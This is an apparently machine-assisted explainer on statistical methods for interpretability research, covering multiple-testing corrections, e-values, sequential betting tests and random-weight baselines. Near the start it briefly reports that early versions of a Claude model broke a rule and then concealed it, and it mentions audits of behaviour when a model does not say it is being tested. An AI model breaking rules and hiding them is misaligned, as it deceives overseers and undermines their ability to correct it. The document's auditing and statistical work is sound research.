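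### Fresh prompts

A researcher who tests on fresh prompts fixes her chosen set as well as her methods before the test, so it doesn't matter how many plots she looked at or how often she changed her measure before then.

A researcher who narrows her search from 32,000 latents to six before testing needs about a third as many test prompts to have an 80% chance of confirming a given latent. A Bonferroni correction for 32,000 latents requires a result about 4.7 standard errors from zero, while a correction for six requires 2.4. A claim about one circuit as a whole needs no correction. If she has enough prompts, runs the test once and reports the result whatever it is, she doesn't need a bound that covers every set she might have chosen.

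Fresh prompts are harder to get when the behaviour is rare. During the development of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a few cases in which early versions of the model broke a rule and then hid what they had done. Its researchers examined the latents in two of these transcripts, and they haven't observed this behaviour in the final version. They could not easily have collected a hundred more cases. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 conversations, finding 200 examples takes about two million conversations. When examples are this scarce, a researcher may have to search and test on the same ones, which makes a simultaneous bound valuable.

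In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers wanted to compare good and bad behaviour in cases where the model did not mention being tested. The final version produced too few such cases for a reliable analysis, so they used an earlier version. This provided new data, but a result about the earlier version may not hold for the version that people use.

The compute needed to repeat an experiment for every revised hypothesis can also be an obstacle. A forward pass through GPT-2 Small takes very little compute, but in some audits a second model holds a long conversation with the model under test, and a grader then reads the transcript. Anthropic used 50 starting prompts for its steering experiments in this setting.

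A researcher who repairs a circuit after a failed test needs new prompts for the next test. Even then, if none of her circuits work, ten rounds of testing at the 5% level give a 40% chance that at least one passes. She can keep that chance to at most 5% by testing each round at the 0.5% level, provided that she decides in advance to stop after ten.

### Putting the choices on the list

If a researcher can foresee the choices she might make, she can include them in the list of candidates. With three ablation methods and four output measures, the 144 heads become 1,728 candidates. Each candidate combines a head, a method and a measure, such as "head 9 in layer 9, replaced by its average, measured by the logit difference". Closed testing then gives a bound for every set of these candidates, so she can see all the results before deciding which method and measure to report.

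The Bonferroni threshold falls from 0.00035 to 0.00003, but a head needs only about a third more prompts to have the same 80% chance of passing. The increase is small because the p-value of a real effect falls very quickly as prompts accumulate.

The longer list makes the count harder to interpret. One important head could count as 12 true findings, one for each combination, so a bound of 12 might describe a single head. The researcher can avoid this by reporting sets that use only one combination. To show that her heads matter under all 12 combinations, she can instead give each head the largest of its 12 p-values. The null hypothesis is then that the head lacks the stated effect under at least one combination, and the list has only 144 candidates again.

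This remedy works for options that the researcher can list. She could list five steering strengths for each of 14 directions, but not every idea she might get from a transcript.

### Evidence that accumulates like money

Even with a fixed list, a researcher may want to keep running prompts until the results are clear. Ordinary p-values aren't valid if she does this. If she runs a two-sided 5% test on all the results so far after each of ten equal batches of prompts, a head with no effect has about a 19% chance of looking significant at least once. She can keep running prompts in this way if she uses e-values, which are measures of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis.

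She can construct an e-value by betting. Suppose each prompt gives a head a score Y between 0 and 1, such as the share of the model's preference for the right name that patching restores. Her null hypothesis is that the head's mean score is at most 0.1. She starts with $1 and, after each prompt, multiplies her money by

1 + λ(Y − 0.1),

where λ is the size of her bet. She can change λ from prompt to prompt as long as she sets it before seeing the next score. It has to be between 0 and 10, so that she bets only on high scores and never goes into debt. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected value of each multiplier is at most 1, whatever she has seen so far. Her expected total therefore never exceeds $1, which makes the total an e-value.

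With λ = 2, a score of 0.4 multiplies her money by 1.6 and a score of 0 multiplies it by 0.8. If half the scores are 0.4 and half are 0, her money grows by 28% every two prompts. She has more than $20 after 26 prompts and about $1,000 after 56.

An amount with an expected value of at most $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching $20, so an e-value of 20 or more rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level. Ville's inequality extends this limit to the chance that the researcher's total ever reaches $20, as in the gambling argument for knockoffs. She can therefore check her total after every prompt and stop whenever she likes.

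### Averaging over heads

To use e-values in closed testing, the researcher needs a local test for each group of heads. She can average the group's e-values and reject the group when the average is at least 20. If every null hypothesis in the group is true, the average is also an e-value, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. This holds however strongly the heads' results depend on one another, so the test requires none of the Simes test's assumptions about dependence.

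Suppose 12 of the 144 heads have e-values of 1,000, and the other 132 have e-values so small that she can treat them as 0. The hardest groups to reject are those that contain all 132 weak heads. If such a group also contains two strong heads, its average e-value is 2,000/134, or 14.9, which is too low to reject it. With three strong heads, the average is 3,000/135, or 22.2, which is high enough. Closed testing therefore rejects every group that contains at least three strong heads, but it doesn't reject a group of only two. The largest unrejected group among the 12 has two members, so d(S) = 12 − 2 = 10.

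With 95% confidence, at least ten of the 12 heads are true findings, but the researcher can't identify any particular one as true, because the average for a single strong head and the 132 weak ones is only 7.5.

The researcher can also convert an e-value to a p-value by dividing 1 by it, so an e-value of 1,000 becomes a p-value of 0.001. The next table compares the bounds for the 12 heads.

| Local test | Dependence allowed | d(S) for the 12 heads |
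|---|---|---|
| Average of e-values | Any | 10 |
| Simes, p = 0.001 | Independence or certain kinds of positive dependence | 10 |
| Simes with Hommel's correction, p = 0.001 | Any | 0 |
| Bonferroni, p = 0.001 | Any | 0 |

Hartog and Lei (2026), in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values*, prove that closed testing with averages always rejects at least as many individual hypotheses as closed testing with Bonferroni tests on these converted p-values. They also warn that e-values can be much weaker than the best p-values when the number of observations is fixed in advance. The betting example illustrates this. For a head whose 56 scores are half 0.4 and half 0, a t-test against a mean of 0.1 gives a p-value of about 0.0002. If all 12 strong heads had such scores, Holm's method would name them all. However, the t-test assumes that the average is roughly normal, while the bet requires only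 that the scores stay between 0 and 1.

The bet also lets her keep adding prompts. To name a strong head, she needs an e-value of at least 20 × 133, or 2,660. If the scores keep following the same pattern, eight more prompts raise each strong head's e-value from about 1,000 to about 2,700, and she can then name all 12. Hartog and Lei prove that this kind of procedure has at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis at any point during the study. The same reasoning covers d(S), because all the bounds depend on the same average over the group of true null hypotheses.

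The researcher may even choose α after seeing the results, though the guarantee then changes. In the example, the lower bound d(S) is 11 at 10%, 10 at 5% and 0 at 1%. Hartog and Lei give a study a penalty of 1/α if it makes any false rejections, however many, so the penalty is 10 if she claimed 10% and 100 if she claimed 1%. The new guarantee is that the average penalty over repeated studies is at most 1, whatever rule she uses to choose α. They show that p-values have no such guarantee, since the average penalty can be infinite with Holm's method.

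Xu and colleagues extend this freedom to the choice of error rate. A researcher who planned to control the false discovery rate can switch to the familywise error rate if the signals are stronger than she expected. Their approach also improves an existing method that controls the false discovery rate under any dependence among the p-values. On a dataset of 4,289 p-values, with the false discovery rate limited to 10%, the improved method made 275 discoveries and the existing one made 225.

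### Hypotheses that arrive one at a time

The researcher in the last example still had to list her 144 heads at the start. If she thinks of a new hypothesis halfway through, she can't compute its e-value from the prompts that gave her the idea, because she would be betting on scores she has already seen.

*Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2025) develops a form of closed testing for this situation. The researcher tests hypotheses one after another, with no fixed number, and can base each one on everything she has learned so far. At any point she can choose any set of the hypotheses already tested and get a lower bound on the number of true findings in it. The bound stays valid whatever she tests later. Each e-value must have an expected value of at most 1 under its null hypothesis, given all the earlier data. In practice this usually means testing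 each new hypothesis on a fresh batch of prompts.

Fischer and Ramdas's algorithm, SeqE-Guard, multiplies e-values instead of averaging them. Whenever the product reaches 20, the algorithm raises the bound by one and removes the largest e-value from the product. Fischer and Ramdas give an example with five hypotheses, which for an interpretability researcher might be five successive ideas about what a latent or head does.

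| Hypothesis | E-value | Product | Bound for all hypotheses so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 1 (remove the 5) |
| 3 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 5 | 14 | 22.4 | 2 (remove the 14) |

At least two of the five hypotheses describe real effects, even though none of the e-values reaches 20, let alone the 100 that a Bonferroni correction would require. Removing the largest e-value allows for the worst case, in which it came from an effect already counted in the bound, so further evidence has to come from the remaining hypotheses.

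The researcher can also report only the first, second and fifth hypotheses, and the bound is still 2. The algorithm accounts for her choice by keeping the e-values below 1 from the hypotheses she left out, so the product is again 4 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 14. Keeping these e-values makes multiplication risky when some are very small. An e-value of 0 would keep the product at 0 and prevent any further increase in the bound. She can avoid this by betting only part of her money on each hypothesis, and Fischer and Ramdas show how such hedging can increase power.

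The result in their title covers all methods of this kind. Suppose the researcher has announced that the first two hypotheses include a true finding. She can't withdraw the announcement when a third hypothesis arrives, so if the test rejected the first two as a group, it must also reject the group of three. The same applies to every later addition. The group of true null hypotheses may keep growing for as long as she works, and the probability that its test ever rejects must stay below 5%. The test must therefore remain valid however often she looks at the results.

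Earlier work had shown that any test with this property either is equivalent to tracking a gambler's money through a series of fair bets or can be improved by a test that is. The factor by which each bet multiplies the money is an e-value. So even if a researcher starts from p-values, her method either uses e-values implicitly or gives weaker bounds than one that does. The theorem covers methods whose bounds are coherent. Fischer and Ramdas call bounds coherent if, when the researcher combines two sets with no hypotheses in common, the bound for the combined set is at least the sum of the two separate bounds, and exceeds the bound for either set by at most the number of hypotheses in the other. They show that some incoherent online methods can't be improved either, but consider the results of those methods too difficult to interpret.

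Online closed testing suits a researcher who keeps revising a circuit. She tests each revision on a new batch of prompts, and weak evidence from several batches can add up. She can decide how many revisions to make as she goes, rather than in advance as she would if she divided a 5% error rate among ten rounds. She has to include the revisions that failed, because leaving out their low e-values could raise the product of the e-values.

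### Certified Interventional Fidelity

In July 2026, Asiaee applied betting to experiments on network internals in a framework called Certified Interventional Fidelity. A researcher using it first declares which inputs she will sample, which interventions she will apply to them, and how she will score each result from 0 to 1. Her claim is about the average score over those inputs and interventions.

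The framework then runs one betting game for every possible value m of that average. In each game, each new score Y multiplies the money by 1 + λ(Y − m), where the bet λ adapts to the earlier scores. The values of m for which the money is still below $20 form a 95% confidence interval. This interval remains valid after every prompt, so the researcher can stop as soon as its lower end passes her target.

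Asiaee applied this to circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the task with Mary and John. The score was again the fraction of the model's preference for the right name that patching restored. The table gives the number of samples he needed to certify an average score of at least 0.90 or 0.95.

| Heads in circuit | Estimated average | Samples for 0.90 | Samples for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
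| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

A simpler interval, which uses only the number of samples and the range of the scores, needed 1,875 samples to certify 0.90 for the largest circuit and could not certify 0.95 for any circuit within 2,000 samples. Betting gives narrower intervals because the scores vary little. After 2,000 samples, its intervals extended about 0.005 to each side of the estimate, compared with 0.070 for the simpler method. The estimates for the 3-head and 7-head circuits differ by only 0.005, so these intervals don't show which is better. To compare two circuits, Asiaee recommends running both on the same samples and betting on the difference.

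The framework also lets a researcher look for failures without distorting the average. She draws some interventions from the distribution she declared and others from wherever she expects failures, then gives less weight to those she has oversampled. In tests on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, this took more samples than ordinary sampling. A sampler that learned from earlier failures needed a median of 118 samples to show that a poor simplification of the network fell short of a target, while ordinary sampling needed 88. To certify a good simplification, the medians were 3,800 and 1,217.

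Asiaee's guarantee covers one claim that the researcher specified in advance. For a scan of K components or circuits, he recommends a Bonferroni correction, which raises the required sum from $20 to $20 × K. In his checklist, he asks researchers who don't correct for a scan to describe their intervals as optimistic.

For whole circuits, this correction is surprisingly practical, because money that grows at a steady rate reaches even a very large target fairly quickly. Correcting for all 2 × 10^43 sets of heads in GPT-2 Small multiplies the number of samples by about 34. If the money grew at the same rate as it did for the 13-head circuit, a researcher could certify an average of 0.90 with roughly 3,500 samples, even if she had used the same samples to search for the circuit, compared with about 100 if she used fresh prompts.

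The correction is more wasteful when she scans individual heads. In the earlier example, each head would need an e-value of 2,880, so none of the 12 with e-values of 1,000 would pass, while averaging guarantees ten true findings. She could instead use the same betting scores directly in closed testing, provided that she bets only on high scores, and then choose the heads afterwards.

Asiaee says the framework can't establish whether a score captures the mechanism a researcher cares about. It estimates the quantity she declared, and his experiments show how much the result depends on that declaration. In the digit classifier, he compressed a layer of 512 units to 256 and compared the two networks while swapping some of their internal values between images. When he swapped each value with a probability of 0.1, the networks agreed 98% of the time, and he could certify agreement of at least 95%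 after 342 samples. With a probability of 0.5, the same two networks agreed only 56% of the time.

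## Networks with random weights: what counts as a true finding

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a method that appears to find a learned mechanism in one is giving a wrong result. Several popular interpretability methods do this. A lower bound on the number of true findings doesn't prevent the error, because the reported candidates can be true findings in the statistical sense even though the network learned none of them.

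### Sentiment in an untrained model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper released in December 2025 and since revised, is named after the scan of a dead salmon. It describes an experiment on BERT, an early Google language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers. The experimenters ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and averaged each layer's activations over each sentence. They then tested whether each layer's principal components, the directions in which these averages vary most, correlated with the reviewer's verdict. Some components passed at p < 0.05 without any correction for multiple testing.

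The correlations were weak, and the experimenters expect a Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg correction to remove them. d(S) would then be 0 for every set of components, as it was for the salmon's voxels.

A dead salmon doesn't respond to photographs, so more scans would not have revealed a response. An untrained BERT, however, does respond to its input. It represents each token by a random list of numbers, but it uses the same list every time, so a review containing "awful" produces different activations from one containing "wonderful". *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that an untrained transformer almost surely gives different activations to different inputs, if rounding is ignored. Negative reviews contain "awful" more often than positive ones, so the activations carry information about whether a review is positive or negative.

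Correction therefore removes these correlations only when the sample is small. With enough data they would become significant, as tiny ablation effects would. A true correlation of 0.05 is less than one standard error from zero with 300 sentences, but five standard errors from zero with 10,000.

A linear probe, which combines all of a layer's activations to predict the verdict, can detect the information with much less data. Probes on the random BERT did better than chance with the same 300 sentences. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on each of 12 layers with random weights, and each probe classifies 60% of 1,000 new sentences correctly. Each result is more than six standard errors above 50%, so closed testing guarantees 12 true findings, even with Bonferroni tests. This bound is correct because all 12 layers carry information about sentiment, but it doesn't show that the network learned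 to recognise sentiment.

### Readable latents without training

Sparse autoencoders can also produce convincing results on random networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to two kinds of random network. The first was the same model before training, and the second had weights redrawn at random to match the mean and variance of the trained ones. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation.

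They trained a separate autoencoder for each version and layer, usually on 100 million tokens, and sampled 100 latents from each. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters described when each latent was active, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples activated the latent. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between trained and random networks, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

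Latents in random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while those in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. A latent that responds only to "wonderful" is easy to describe, and it may help predict a review's verdict even after accounting for all the other latents. It could therefore be a true finding in a knockoff analysis of a network that had learned nothing.

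Heap and colleagues allow that autoencoders may find more in trained models than in random ones. They cite earlier work on chess, where autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from the trained networks. Language may be unusual because individual words are already rare and meaningful before a network processes them.

### A perfect alignment with an untrained model

Intervening on a network doesn't always avoid the problem. Sutter and colleagues studied causal abstraction, in which a researcher proposes an algorithm and looks for the part of the network that plays the role of one of the algorithm's variables. For the task with Mary and John, their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the person giving the drink was named first or second. The algorithm then outputs the other name.

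To test this, they passed a middle layer's activations through a reversible map they had trained on a million interventions. They replaced half of the resulting numbers with those from another sentence, reversed the map, and let the network finish its computation. The score was the share of cases in which the network then gave the name the algorithm predicted.

With a complex enough non-linear map, the score reached 100% for untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Linear maps came close to 100% only for fully trained networks. Sutter and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network. One assumption is that the network can do the task, so the evidence about untrained models comes from the experiments rather than the proof.

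The test sentences were new to the map but used names from its training data, so a test on fresh prompts with the same names would have confirmed the result. When the test used different names, no map worked for the untrained model, while a non-linear map still scored 100% on the trained model. The null hypothesis that the score is at most 90% on sentences with the training names is false for both networks. To tell the networks apart, a researcher has to test a claim about new names.

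Ablating single heads is less vulnerable. An untrained GPT-2 Small should have almost no systematic preference for the right name, so ablating a head can't reduce performance much. If the researcher requires a minimum effect of 2% of the trained model's logit difference, an untrained model should produce few true findings, if any.

### Random copies as the null hypothesis

For claims about learning, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a null hypothesis that takes random networks into account. The researcher makes B copies of the network with random weights, applies her whole method to each one, and computes

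p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1).

If training made no difference, the trained network would be like one more random copy, and the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less would be at most 5%. The paper applies this test to probes on each layer of two trained models, with 100 random copies of each model.

| Property to predict | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random copies |
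|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | BERT | All layers do better | No layer clearly does better |
| Part of speech of a word | BERT | All layers do better | Only the middle layers do better |
| Latitude and longitude of a place | Pythia-160M | All layers do better | The final layers do better |

A layer that fails the comparison can still contain the information. Much of what a probe needs to identify a part of speech is in the token itself and survives random layers. For sentiment, the later layers' advantage over the random copies grew, so a larger experiment might have detected it.

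The researcher also has to decide what to randomise. In the experiment with place names, the copies kept the trained model's token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and a probe after the random layers explained 38%. Comparing the trained model with these copies measures what the trained layers add to the embeddings. Randomising the embeddings too would measure the effect of training as a whole. Shuffling the labels takes less compute, but it tests only for an association with the labels, which random networks also have.

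### From whole layers to single candidates

In principle, the same formula gives a p-value for each candidate. The score could be one head's accuracy at predicting sentiment, which the researcher would compare with the accuracy of a head in the same layer of each copy. But, as with sign-flipping, the number of copies limits how small a p-value can be. The table gives the minimum number of copies needed for a single candidate to pass a Bonferroni correction at 5%.

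| Candidates | Random copies needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19 |
| 12 layers | 239 |
| 144 heads | 2,879 |
| 512 latents | 10,239 |
| 32,491 edges | 649,819 |

Simes tests help only a little. If 30 of the 144 heads beat all 100 copies and the others have p-values above 0.05, the lower bound on the number of true findings among the 30 is 2. Assuming the copies' scores are normally distributed would give smaller p-values, but they would have the same weakness in the tails as those from a t-test.

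A candidate may also have no counterpart in the copies. Heads are fairly easy to handle, because the 12 heads in a layer are interchangeable before training, so any of them can represent a random head from that layer. If the researcher picked a head because it scored highest in its layer, she should compare it with the highest-scoring head in that layer of each copy. Latents are harder because each copy needs its own autoencoder, and latent 8905 in one autoencoder is unrelated to latent 8905 in another. Matching latents by direction doesn't help either, because the directions in a random network have no fixed relation to those in the trained one.

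A researcher who counts candidates does not have to match them. Suppose she decides in advance to count latents whose correlation with the verdict is above 0.3. She finds 200 in the trained network and at most 60 in any of 19 random copies. If the latents that do not reflect training behave like latents from another random copy, there is at most a 1 in 20 chance that more than 60 of them exceed 0.3. With 95% confidence, then, at least 140 of the 200 reflect training. The limit of 60 also applies to any subset, so if she reports 100 of the 200, at least 40 of those reflect training.

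This needs only 19 copies, but it provides no information about a set of 60 or fewer. It also depends on an assumption that is hard to check, because training changes the whole network rather than leaving some latents in their random state. The type of copy can matter too. Heap and colleagues found that, on several measures, weights redrawn to match the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model's than the original untrained weights did, so a researcher who used the untrained weights might attribute too much to learning.

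### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four reasons why an explanation of a network can be wrong or unreliable. A lower bound on the number of true findings addresses only some of them.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Does a true-finding bound help? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, random seed or settings, or lacks a correction for multiple testing | Yes, for chance variation between prompts and for the choice among listed candidates |
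| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly | Only if the null hypotheses are about fit |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | No |
| Mismatch between quantity and claim | The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another | No |

Unstable edge scores are an example of estimation error. The bound covers differences between seeds or settings only if the researcher lists those seeds or settings as candidates or samples them in the experiment.

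The bound can reveal misspecification when the candidates are whole circuits tested for faithfulness, but not when they are single heads or edges. If none of the whole circuits searched is good, the bound should be 0.

The experiment with the random BERT has two problems. One is estimation error, and the other is that the finding doesn't match the claim when a researcher presents information about sentiment as evidence of learning. Comparing the trained network with random copies addresses much of this, but doesn't show that the trained network uses the information.

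### Many circuits for one behaviour

Non-identifiability is the hardest of these problems for a method that counts true findings, because there may be no definite number to estimate. One cause is overdetermination, in which several routes are each sufficient to produce the same output, as happens with backup heads and parallel paths.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. The input is 0 or 1, components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly when B is set to 0. A circuit containing only B does the same when A is set to 0, as does a circuit containing both. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves two, and since A and B are interchangeable, there is no reason to choose one over the other.

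If the researcher instead sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. The equivalent experiment on B rules out the circuit containing only A, leaving only the circuit with both components.

The number of true findings also depends on the intervention. Setting either component to 0 on its own does nothing, as with redundant heads, so neither is a true finding. But setting either one to 1 changes the output whenever the input is 0, so by that test both are true findings. The right intervention is easy to see in this tiny network, but finding it is an unsolved problem in large networks, where the alternative routes may operate only on some inputs.

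Overdetermination is common even in very small trained networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They checked every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each of their neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total.

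That total overstates how much the interpretations differ. For one circuit in another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations. The first two differ only in the gate they assign to the output neuron, and those gates give different outputs only when both of the neuron's inputs are 0, which never happens in that network. Other differences are substantial. A certain neuron computes "not both inputs" in half of the interpretations and "neither input" in the other half.

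As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no trained network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate also had several explanations. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

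If a true finding is a circuit that computes XOR perfectly, the small network has 85 of them, and a lower bound of 85 would be correct. More data won't help a researcher determine how many of the 85 are the network's real mechanism, because all of them already give the right output for every input. That number is undefined until she specifies which interventions a circuit must predict and when two circuits count as the same. Choosing the simplest circuit doesn't solve this, since Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments.

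### Judging an explanation by its use

One pragmatic response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique, and that researchers should judge it by the predictions and interventions it supports. Méloux and colleagues cite a dispute about a method that intervenes on directions in a network's activations. Critics warned that the method could activate pathways the network doesn't normally use, and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied, in part, that the resulting explanations still let researchers predict and control the network's behaviour.

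The pragmatic view fits well with true-finding bounds. The null hypothesis for a circuit could be that it correctly predicts the results of at most 90% of a specified set of interventions on new prompts. Several incompatible circuits could then all be true findings, because a true finding would only mean that the circuit correctly predicts more than 90% of those results.

The researcher still has to specify where the predictions should hold, because the map for the untrained Pythia model supported accurate interventions with familiar names but failed with new ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which largely shares the pragmatic view, says that a test of usefulness also needs a measure of uncertainty and a comparison with random networks. It argues that researchers who believe a network implements one particular algorithm face the same problem, since they need evidence that rules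 out the alternatives.

The choice between circuits that fit equally well can also depend on the purpose of the explanation. In the example with two components, a researcher who only wants to predict the output can use the circuit with A, with B or with both. To switch the behaviour off, she needs the circuit with both, because removing A alone would change nothing.
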